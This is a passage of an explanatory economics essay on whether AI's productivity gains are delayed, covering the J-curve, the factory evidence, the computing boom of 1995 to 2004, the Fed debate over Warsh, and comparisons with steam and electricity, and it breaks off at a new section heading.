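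A gap of that size could have another cause. For example, managers who have never considered AI have no reason to complain about a lack of AI experts, and their plants may be behind in other ways too. But the researchers also checked plants where the instrument made no difference to AI use and found no difference in performance, as their assumption requires.

The Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* reported "causal evidence" of a J-curve in its abstract, but the later version of December 2025 does not aim for definitive causal estimates. The smaller loss, 1.33 percent, is the safer guide to an ordinary plant, and the larger one suggests that some plants do much worse.

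### Which factories recovered

Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their fall in TFP was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked, such as tracking production targets and reviewing problems regularly. McElheran and colleagues cite a study of an American car factory where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the process for everyone. A new AI system can disrupt a routine like this before the factory has anything as good to replace it.

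Younger firms, which had fewer routines to lose, did better, especially start-ups that were trying to grow. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent.

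These gains apply only to firms that survived. The researchers could not see what year each plant first used AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they cannot date the turning point. Faster growth may also just return plants to their starting level. An extra 2 percent would make up for a 1.33 percent loss, but would recover little of a 44 percent loss.

Part of the benefit may appear at a firm's other plants. Plants that used no AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere had about 40 percent higher labour productivity. This estimate also relies on an instrumental variable, so its size deserves the same suspicion as the 44 percent estimate. But if plants do share what they learn, comparing plants with and without AI will make adoption look worse for the firm than it was.

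### Lost output and uncounted output

The insurance company's dip appeared only in the accounts, which left out something its 50 employees produced. A factory can also actually produce less. McElheran and colleagues describe a production line run by an algorithm that learns by trying new settings, some of which produce less than the old ones would have. A firm may also have to run a second line as a backup in case the AI fails.

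Better statistics would remove the insurer's dip, but they wouldn't restore the output the factory lost. A firm also has to cover a real loss, so one with little cash may fail before the recovery, even if the investment would have been worthwhile.

McElheran and colleagues think that the early losses in manufacturing come mainly from real disruption. Plants with more AI held more half-finished goods, which firms often keep as a buffer when production is unreliable. They also bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. This is good evidence that AI disrupted factory work, but weaker evidence about how much of the fall in TFP the disruption caused, because the researchers could not observe most of the intangible investment made at the same time.

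In practice, the cost of disruption is hard to separate from intangible investment. The algorithm's failed trials waste output, but they also show which settings to avoid, and that knowledge is an asset. The stock-market method cannot separate the two at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the cost of disruption as intangible investment, so their estimates of hidden capital include both.

### Can a J-curve excuse any absence of gains?

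In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson warns that even persistently slow productivity growth while AI is widely used would not show that AI was having no effect. He and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity growth for well over a decade. A sceptic can fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory if a decade of slow growth would not.

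The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimated how much hidden investment it would take for AI to explain the slowdown in US economic growth. Growth had fallen from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017, a difference worth $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016. The paper calculated that AI could account for the whole shortfall if each of those dollars went with another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment, which it called "not implausible". But it had derived those amounts from the shortfall itself, so a larger shortfall would simply have produced larger amounts. It accepted that AI spending had been too small to explain much of the slowdown in earlier years.

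The theory can explain only a limited amount of missing growth, because uncounted investment hides gains only while it keeps growing. To understate TFP growth by one percentage point in a single year, uncounted investment must rise that year by at least 1 percent of the economy's output. To understate it by that much every year for ten years, uncounted investment must reach roughly a tenth of output, and somewhat more once the accumulated capital begins to raise measured growth. Reorganisation on that scale would be hard to overlook.

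The J-curve could hide explosive growth for a year or two at most, but it could hide a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year for much longer. People who expect AI to have a modest effect can therefore reasonably cite it to explain why no effect appears in the data yet.

Evidence other than the productivity figures could also disprove the theory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose checking whether investment in a technology creates significant intangible capital. If it doesn't, they would not class the technology as general-purpose, and there would be no hidden investment to explain weak growth. Given the problems with share prices, a more convincing test would look directly at how firms use their employees' time. If most firms were adding AI to their existing routines with little training or redesign, the J-curve would be a poor explanation for the missing gains.

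The strongest evidence against a J-curve would be measured productivity growth that stayed low for several years after spending on AI and the reorganisation around it stopped growing quickly. The model implies that measured growth should then rise above its true rate, as the uncounted capital begins to add to output. If it didn't, either the hidden investment was never large or it was worth less than firms paid for it. This test has no fixed date because it depends on when spending growth slows, but spending cannot keep growing quickly forever.

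The model also does not show which phase AI has reached. Syverson wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to know with much precision, while Brynjolfsson argued the same year that the gains had begun. Factory data may answer the question sooner than national statistics, because plants that adopted AI before 2017 have now had about a decade to overtake similar plants that did not.

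## Computing: the missing gains, the boom and its end

The J-curve is one answer to a puzzle about computers that economists had argued over since the 1980s. In July 1987 Robert Solow, who had introduced growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists still call this puzzle Solow's paradox. US productivity growth almost doubled in 1995, then fell back to its old rate in 2004.

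### Explanations for the missing gains

The remark caught on because productivity was already growing slowly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US labour productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, and TFP by 1.9 percent. After 1973 the rates fell to 1.1 and 0.2 percent. Many people hoped that computers would bring the old rates back.

Triplett reviews seven explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity. The simplest is that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much, as Oliner and Sichel's growth accounting suggested. Computers made up about 14 percent of business spending on equipment in 1997, but they became obsolete so quickly that their share of the capital stock stayed very small.

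Oliner and Sichel also tried the most favourable evidence from individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had used a survey of 367 firms, with combined sales of nearly $2 trillion, to estimate the return on computers between 1987 and 1991. A dollar of computing equipment seemed to produce 81 cents of output a year before depreciation, compared with the 37 cents Oliner and Sichel had assumed. Using the higher figure raised their estimate of computers' contribution to growth to only 0.35 of a percentage point a year, while the slowdown of the 1970s had reduced growth by about one and a half points. Computers could therefore be an excellent investment for the firms that bought them and still add little to national growth.

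Triplett points out that computers' small share doesn't explain why TFP growth had nearly vanished, because TFP growth excludes the contribution of computers as an input. He quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem" and suggested looking at what was happening to science and inventiveness. If Griliches was right, the weak productivity figures were not good evidence against computers.

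Some economists blamed the statistics. Banks and insurers were heavy users of computers, and their output is hard to define. A cash machine that works at midnight helps customers but may add nothing to measured output. Others thought the official figures exaggerated how much computers had improved, since a far faster computer doesn't make typing a letter much faster. Triplett rejects this second complaint because the buyer has paid for the extra capacity, whether or not it is used.

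Triplett also considers whether computers were less useful than people thought. Stories of companies whose new computer systems had failed were common. Another explanation is that people impressed by the number of new products weren't comparing it with the number that already existed. An economy with 1,000 products needs 100 new ones to expand its range by 10 percent, but an economy with 10,000 needs 1,000. The number of new products can therefore rise every year while the rate of improvement falls.

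### Firms that gained after several years

The remaining explanation was delay, which Paul David had illustrated with the electric motor. The best evidence for it came from *Computing Productivity* (2003), in which Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared the growth of each firm's computer capital with that of its output and productivity. Measured over one year, computers added about as much as an ordinary investment should, but measured over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

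Brynjolfsson and Hitt's explanation is that a firm can install computers quickly but needs years to retrain its staff and change how it works. An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), gives the example of a wholesaler that computerised its stock control and then reorganised how it handled goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. The firm kept far less stock of each item but offered many more items, so its total inventory hardly changed and didn't reflect the improvement.

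The fivefold figure includes the return on the retraining and reorganisation, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt did not count as an input, so it is not pure profit. Errors in the data could also produce some of the pattern. If a firm records its computers a few months late, a one-year comparison may miss much of their effect, while a seven-year comparison will capture most of it.

Still, other work by the same two economists supports their explanation. According to *Beyond the productivity paradox*, AcaWiki's summary of one of their articles, firms that combined information technology with decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could be worse off than if they had bought none.

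Five to seven years is much shorter than the decades American factories needed for electric motors. But that is the wait within one firm, and firms did not all start at the same time.

### Dividing up the surge of 1995 to 2004

From 1995 to 2004, US output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) uses growth accounting to measure separately the gains from making IT and the gains from using it. If a chipmaker gets twice the computing power out of the same factory and staff, that is total factor productivity (TFP) growth in making IT. If a bank then buys more computers because they have become cheaper, its employees have more capital to work with, and the resulting rise in their output per hour is a gain from using IT.

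The table gives each source's contribution to the growth of labour productivity in US nonfarm business, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT (more IT capital per hour) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT (TFP growth in IT industries) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
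| Labour composition | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Short-run adjustments | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Growth of labour productivity (percent) | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

(The short-run adjustments allow for how hard firms were running their staff and machines, and for output lost while they installed new equipment. The columns add up only approximately because of rounding.)

Productivity growth rose by 1.5 percentage points after 1995. Making IT and using it contributed almost equally to that rise, and together they account for 0.73 of a point, or about half. Most of the increase from making IT came from chips, whose contribution to productivity growth rose from 0.09 to 0.37 of a point, while that of computer hardware stayed at 0.17.

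Nearly all of the other half came from faster TFP growth in the rest of the economy, and economists disagree about its cause. If firms became more efficient by reorganising around their computers, IT caused almost the whole surge. Economists at the Chicago Fed (2003) argued that IT could explain at least some of this faster growth. They compared IT with electric power and thought productivity would probably keep growing fairly strongly for an extended period, but the surge ended about a year later.

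Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had taken the opposite view in 1999, accepting that the computer industry had become vastly more productive but seeing little sign that its customers had. The table is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim, because TFP growth outside the IT industries rose from 0.13 to 0.90 percentage points. But it doesn't show that computers caused the rise. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that IT was central to the revival up to 2000 and less important afterwards. After 2000, companies whose profits were under pressure seem to have raised productivity by restructuring and cutting costs, which they could not keep doing indefinitely.

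### Which industries led, and why Europe gained less

Durable-goods manufacturing, which includes chips and computers, was central to the surge, especially in the United States, according to *The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth* (2016). Wholesale and retail trade made some of the largest gains among the industries that bought computers.

Western Europe had no comparable surge. It made fewer chips and computers, so it gained less from the rapid progress in producing them. European firms could buy the same machines as American ones, but they seem to have got less out of them. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied multinational companies in Europe to find out why. American-owned businesses there got more output from their IT than businesses with other foreign owners, although they faced the same laws and customers. The economists attributed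 most of the difference to management, since American firms were quicker to reward good performers and to move or dismiss poor ones.

This fits the evidence from electrification, where countries with access to the same motors also gained very different amounts.

### The slowdown after 2004

After 2004, labour productivity growth fell back to 1.56 percent a year, the same rate as before the surge. The combined contribution of making and using IT fell by 0.86 percentage points, and the contribution of TFP growth in other industries fell by 0.84. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, which may have prolonged it.

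One possible explanation is that the gains continued in forms that statisticians don't count, such as free search engines and social networks. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) reports Chad Syverson's estimate that the slowdown had cost the United States about $2.7 trillion in lost output since the end of 2004. To make up for that, the benefits people got from IT beyond what they paid would have to be five times as large as measured. Mismeasurement is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, though it could explain a small part.

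Another explanation is that the technology had begun to improve more slowly. Official price indexes seemed to support this, since they showed chip prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s. But Byrne and colleagues found that chips were still improving quickly, and their preliminary results suggested that the official index had missed much of the fall in prices.

They concluded that the IT revolution was not over. IT was still contributing 0.64 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, more than a third of the total. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8 percent a year, and thought 2.5 percent was plausible if faster progress in IT led to more innovation elsewhere. Over the rest of the 2010s, growth fell short of even the lower figure. So even if they were right about chips, fast technical progress did not bring the surge back. Forecasting AI's economic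 effects from its rapid technical progress is difficult for the same reason.

### One short wave or the first of two?

Gordon thought the gains from computing were mostly over. Gordon's 2013 article on US productivity in the International Productivity Monitor was subtitled "The Slowdown Has Returned After a Temporary Revival". Gordon argues at length in the book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed nearly every part of life, including travel, housework and factory production, while computers mainly changed how people communicate, entertain themselves and handle information. Offices could replace paper files with computers only once, and most had done so by about 2004.

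The sizes of the two waves support Gordon. During the nine-year computer surge, output per hour grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than before or after, which left it about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. By Triplett's figures, growth from 1948 to 1973 was 1.8 points a year faster than in the period that followed. Over 25 years, a difference of that size adds more than 50 percent. The computer surge was also shorter than the 20 to 30 years of strong growth that ITIF considers typical once a general-purpose technology becomes good and cheap enough.

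It is less clear that a few great inventions caused the longer wave. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer tested this idea for 1899 to 1941 and rejected it, finding that growth came from a wide range of industries. If they are right, Gordon is comparing computers with the combined effect of many unrelated improvements, and almost any single technology would look weak in that comparison. But their data don't show what drove the fast growth after the war.

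Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, agreed that the surge had ended but was more hopeful. He compared productivity growth in the computer era with growth during electrification. In both eras, about a decade of fast growth followed a long wait, and then growth slowed. Growth picked up again after electrification's slowdown, so the boom of 1995 to 2004 might be only the first of two.

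At the time, the slowdown had lasted about as long as the earlier one. If computing had followed electricity's timetable, productivity growth should have picked up soon after 2012, but it stayed low for the rest of the decade. The comparison is also loose, because productivity can recover for reasons unrelated to a technology introduced decades earlier.

A later recovery would not settle the argument between Gordon and Syverson either, because AI runs on chips and software, and economists could disagree about whether it is part of computing. They could treat an AI boom as the late arrival of Syverson's second wave, or count AI as a new technology and say that computing had a single short wave, as Gordon claimed.

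### How each side uses the episode

People who expect large gains from AI emphasise that the productivity surge did come. Anyone who took Solow's remark to mean that computers would never raise productivity would have been wrong within a decade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe AI as a "redux" of Solow's paradox and argue that optimism about a technology can be well founded even when the statistics are disappointing.

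Sceptics emphasise that the surge ended. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that the United States has had only one brief burst of productivity growth since the 1970s, and thinks we would be fortunate if AI matched it. A spreadsheet calculates correctly every time, but a person often has to check an AI system's writing, which uses up some of the time saved. This is a reason to expect smaller productivity gains from AI than from computers, but it becomes less convincing as AI makes fewer mistakes.

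Both sides have the history right. It is good evidence that large productivity gains can follow a slow start, and that the gains can end while the technology is still improving. It is much weaker evidence for explosive growth, because even at the height of the computer boom, output per hour grew only slightly faster than it had from 1948 to 1973.

### Greenspan's bet and Warsh's appeal to it

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006, spotted the surge before it appeared in the official figures. *'90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that in the mid-1990s wages were rising but inflation was not, and that many of Greenspan's colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before prices took off.

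Whether higher wages lead to higher prices depends on productivity. If wages rise by 4 percent and output per hour by 1 percent, the labour cost of each product rises by about 3 percent. If output per hour rises by 3 percent instead, the labour cost rises by only about 1 percent, and firms have little reason to charge more.

The official data showed no such improvement in productivity, but Greenspan did not trust them. Companies were telling the Fed about remarkable savings from computers. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* adds that Greenspan combined firms' own figures on productivity and profits with evidence on their technology spending. Fed staff then went through decades of official statistics, which showed productivity in services falling for years even though service firms faced strong competition and were investing heavily in technology. Greenspan thought this implausible,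 and in September 1996 the Fed's policymakers agreed to hold off on raising rates.

The economy then grew by more than 4 percent a year from 1997 to 2000. Inflation stayed below 2 percent for 17 months in a row, and unemployment fell to 3.8 percent. The official productivity figures eventually rose too.

Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Fed, has argued that AI could do something similar. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin 2026) quotes a November 2025 newspaper column in which he called AI "a significant disinflationary force". He has also argued that higher productivity from AI could justify lower interest rates. In an August 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Warsh cited Gordon's book, then said times had changed and the world had reached "a hinge point in history".

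By November, Warsh was suggesting that the gains might last much longer than those of the 1990s. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports a speech in which Warsh said AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned that share prices could fall sharply if the returns on AI investment disappointed.

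Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, objects that Greenspan only decided not to raise rates, which is different from cutting them. Greenspan was also responding to low inflation despite rising wages, which suggested that productivity had already improved. The Fed had no such sign in 2026, when inflation had been above its 2 percent target for almost six years. Warsh's case for lower rates depended more on gains that were still to come.

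If the gains do come, they could push interest rates up. Fed governor Michael Barr argues that firms will borrow to invest in AI, while households will save less because they expect higher wages. Both would raise the demand for loans relative to the supply of savings. Roubini (2026) argues that faster productivity growth implies a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation), so AI may not justify a lower official rate even if it lowers inflation.

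Greenspan's own record supports this objection. Starting in mid-1999, during the productivity boom, the Fed raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year. The economist Dario Perkins complains that Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remember only the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996.

Greenspan also had help from outside the computer industry. Countries were cutting tariffs, immigration to the United States was surging, and the federal government was running budget surpluses, so it is hard to know how much of the low inflation of the 1990s came from productivity. By 2026 tariffs were higher, the US government was restricting immigration, and deficits were large.

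Timing may be Warsh's greatest difficulty. Companies must build data centres before they can benefit from AI, and construction uses chips, copper and electricity that other buyers also want. Levin reports that the prices of personal computers and related equipment rose by 9.7 percent in a year, partly because AI companies were buying so much memory. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said that AI's effect on prices was clear but that its impact on productivity "remains unclear". Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warns that the Fed could cut rates too early if it takes for granted that AI will lower inflation.

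Despite Warsh's argument for cutting rates, the Fed raised them by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026 and left them at 3.75 to 4 percent in October. In November, after inflation rose again, many of Warsh's colleagues signalled they would support further increases.

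## How long the delay lasts: from steam to AI

Warsh's case for lower interest rates depends on when AI's gains arrive, and the delay has varied widely among past technologies. Electricity took about 40 years to produce its largest gains in American productivity. Steam took about twice as long in Britain, while personal computers took less than 20 years.

### Why steam took so long

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, and popular histories give it much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts tested that claim in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), using much the same growth accounting that Oliner and Sichel had used for computers.

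Crafts counted two kinds of gain from steam. Extra engines gave each worker more power, and better engines made that power cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of British output. Spread over 40 years, that added 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

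The table shows how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth in the first 60 years after Watt's patent. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, when railways supplied about two-thirds of it. Engines in mines and factories contributed most after 1870. Crafts put the delay at about 80 years in an earlier draft, but the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the patent. These figures correspond to the start and end of the 1850–1870 peak.

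Early steam engines burned too much coal. Work that took 12.5 pounds of coal in a Watt engine took 5 pounds in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure engines early because coal was very expensive there. In textile mills, these engines did not pay until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Progress accelerated after 1850, when physicists explained why high pressure saved fuel.

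Until then, many manufacturers found water wheels cheaper. Steam caught up with water power only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Steam engines still made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital that year. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most service businesses used hardly any.

These figures leave out inventions that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts thinks there were few before 1850, because inventors had originally developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. In an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), he considered a deliberately generous estimate that credits steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That adds 0.22 of a percentage point a year to steam's contribution, which is still smaller than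 computing's before 1995.

Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because the engines were expensive to run for decades. Electric motors worked well much earlier in their history, but owners had to redesign their factories to get the most from them. AI could face either problem, and the two might not last equally long.

### Have the delays become shorter?

The table compares the three technologies. The contributions come from Crafts's two papers, and the dates for personal computers come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025).

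| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1769, Watt's patent | 1882, Edison's New York power supply | 1981, first mass-market personal computer |
| Half adoption | About 1830, level with water power | About 1919, half of factory drive | About 2001, half of homes |
| Peak contribution | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | 1996–2000 |
| Size of peak (percentage points a year) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
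| Years from start to peak period | 81–101 | 37–47 | 15–19 |

(The steam figure is for output per worker and the others are for total output, which makes steam look slightly smaller by comparison. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 comes from an estimate of the gains from reorganising factories. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer later put electricity's effect on other manufacturers at only 0.16.)

Crafts concluded that the delays had become shorter. He argued in 2001 that the real puzzle about computers was why economists had expected so much from them so soon. He later applied the same history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021). According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he expected AI to affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity had. Western countries now have better science,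 higher research spending and more developed capital markets, so they can exploit a new technology faster.

The trend in the table depends on the starting dates, however. Companies began buying mainframe computers in the 1950s, and counting from then makes computing's delay more than 40 years, about the same as electricity's. Steam's delay is much shorter if counted from 1830, when Britain's first major railway opened, because railways made their largest contribution within 20 to 40 years. AI has no obvious starting date either, since some factories were using machine vision before ChatGPT appeared.

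If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 was AI's equivalent of the first mass-market personal computer, AI's contribution would peak between 2037 and 2041 on the computer's timetable, or between 2059 and 2069 on electricity's. Three historical examples are too few for a forecaster to know which timetable to choose.

Measuring the delay from widespread adoption doesn't narrow the range much. Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked 20 to 40 years after steam matched water power, while the productivity surge from electricity began at about the time it came to drive half of factory machinery. Computing's contribution peaked before half of American homes had a computer, though offices had bought computers earlier.

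Prices are better evidence that AI's delay could be short. In a Lancashire textile mill, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam took 80 years to fall by 80 percent, from £20.40 in 1830 to £4 in 1910. Baily and colleagues found that the price of computing power from graphics processors fell by 24 percent a year, a rate that would cut it by 80 percent in about six years. AI is therefore unlikely to stay too expensive for most uses for as long as steam did, though companies will still have to retrain their staff.

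### How many people use AI, and how much

Surveys show people have taken up AI unusually fast. Appel and colleagues, who work for the AI company Anthropic, report that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. Personal computers took 20 years to reach most American homes, and electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households.

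The 40 percent figure comes from the polling firm Gallup. By the third quarter of 2026 it had risen to 53 percent, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). But this measure counts anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16 percent of employees used it every day.

Adoption by businesses looks lower. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Each business counts equally in this figure, whatever its size, and small firms use AI less. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that 52 percent of large European firms use AI but only 17 percent of small ones. Employees can also use a chatbot before their employer adopts AI.

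Even firms that have adopted AI may hardly use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that 40 percent of US adults use generative AI, but that it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers.

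Those hours are probably out of date, because use has grown quickly within firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that pay for the business version of ChatGPT, using their records to measure how much text it produced in tokens (words or parts of words). The total rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted the product by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers.

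A fourfold rise in nine months is much faster than anything in the history of steam or electric power. But the rise is in the amount of text that AI produces, and a longer answer isn't necessarily more useful. The researchers, who worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, also found that organisations were still learning how to fit AI into their work. The customers they studied were not typical, since among US public companies, adopters were larger than other firms and spent more on research.

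What people use AI for also matters. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Businesses that build Anthropic's Claude models into their own software use them more heavily, according to Anthropic's data. In 77 percent of those uses, the aim is for Claude to complete a task, compared with about half of conversations on Anthropic's chat website.

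### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a slow spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society much as other powerful technologies have. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they compare it with electricity.

They divide this process into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays. An AI system can pass the bar exam, for example, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job, so a company still has to turn the model into a product that helps with legal work. The law firm may then have to change who checks documents and how it charges clients. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to affect jobs slowly, mainly because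 of the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation.

Slow adoption can also delay improvements in the technology. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises the argument using self-driving cars and software that books travel. Developers have to try such systems in real conditions to find out where they fail. Collecting this data takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

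The argument doesn't require AI research to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. On this reasoning, even the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's systems found in 2026 is not evidence against it. Fast adoption would be evidence against it, which is why they dispute the adoption figures so strongly.

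They object, for instance, to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. People often try a well-publicised product out of curiosity, and a year later ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users. Two months is also far too short for people to change how they work. But curiosity is a less likely explanation for the more recent figures, because organisations that had already been paying for ChatGPT used it much more in 2026.

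The slow reorganisation of American factories supports the forecast that AI's productivity gains will take decades to arrive, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study of computers supports it less. The study found a delay of five to seven years within firms. If most firms adopted AI within a few years of each other, a delay of that length would not add up to 30 or 40 years for the whole economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that some users can move faster. They point out that a criminal who uses AI for a cyberattack does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt. The same may be true of a start-up that has no old routines to replace. Unit drive spread more easily among firms building new factories, and younger manufacturers did better with AI in McElheran and colleagues' data. If AI spreads mainly through new firms, the speed of its spread will depend on how quickly they can take customers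 from old ones.

### Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

People who expect faster adoption point out that AI runs on devices people already own. A company in 1900 had to buy motors and perhaps build a power plant, but a company today can give every employee a chatbot in an afternoon. This removes a cause of earlier delays, especially for steam, which was too expensive for most users until the mid-nineteenth century.

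Narayanan and Kapoor reply that instant access has probably made AI spread only slightly faster. They say it feels much faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not to. They probably understate the effect of instant access, given how long high prices delayed computers and the internet. But instant access doesn't shorten the delay that begins after a firm has the technology. On Brynjolfsson and Hitt's timetable, a firm that adopted AI in 2025 would get its full benefit between 2030 and 2032.

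AI is also easier to learn than earlier technologies because people can use it by typing or speaking ordinary language. This helps explain why so many employees have tried it without training. But people don't always find the most useful features on their own. Almost a year after OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

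Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence of slow adoption, but later events weaken their case. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to a thinking model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle for everyone at once by changing its software, whereas a manufacturer of electric motors could not have rearranged its customers' factories so quickly.

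However, a company is harder to change than a product's settings. An employee can explain a task to AI in plain English, but the explanation may depend on contracts, customer records and unwritten habits that nobody has gathered in one place. Appel and colleagues found that businesses need to give AI the right background information for complex work. They suggest that the cost of organising data may hold back adoption at some firms.

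More radically, AI might do some of the reorganising itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the point that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology, and that AI might now do this. It could, for example, clean up a company's records, write the software that connects its old systems and train its staff. If so, the precedents would be a poor guide, because a steam engine could not help its owner plan a new factory.

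AI agents can already do some of this work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of them had built a simple computer operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that agents could now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They also noted that the "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not explained how much effort went into it. A firm that wants AI to redesign a department also needs someone to decide what the new department should do.

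Other obstacles can be removed only if people agree to change. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from delaying an upgrade is obvious. AI could write replacement software, but regulators, airlines and controllers would still have to agree to use it. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread unevenly, with software companies adopting it much faster than hospitals or airports.

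Adoption surveys can't show whether AI is shortening the reorganisation, since they count a firm as soon as it starts using AI. Researchers would need to know when each firm adopted AI and how its productivity changed afterwards. If AI can do much of the work of reorganising, firms that adopted it in 2026 should become more productive sooner after adopting it than firms that adopted it in 2023.

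## One-time gains from a limited set of tasks

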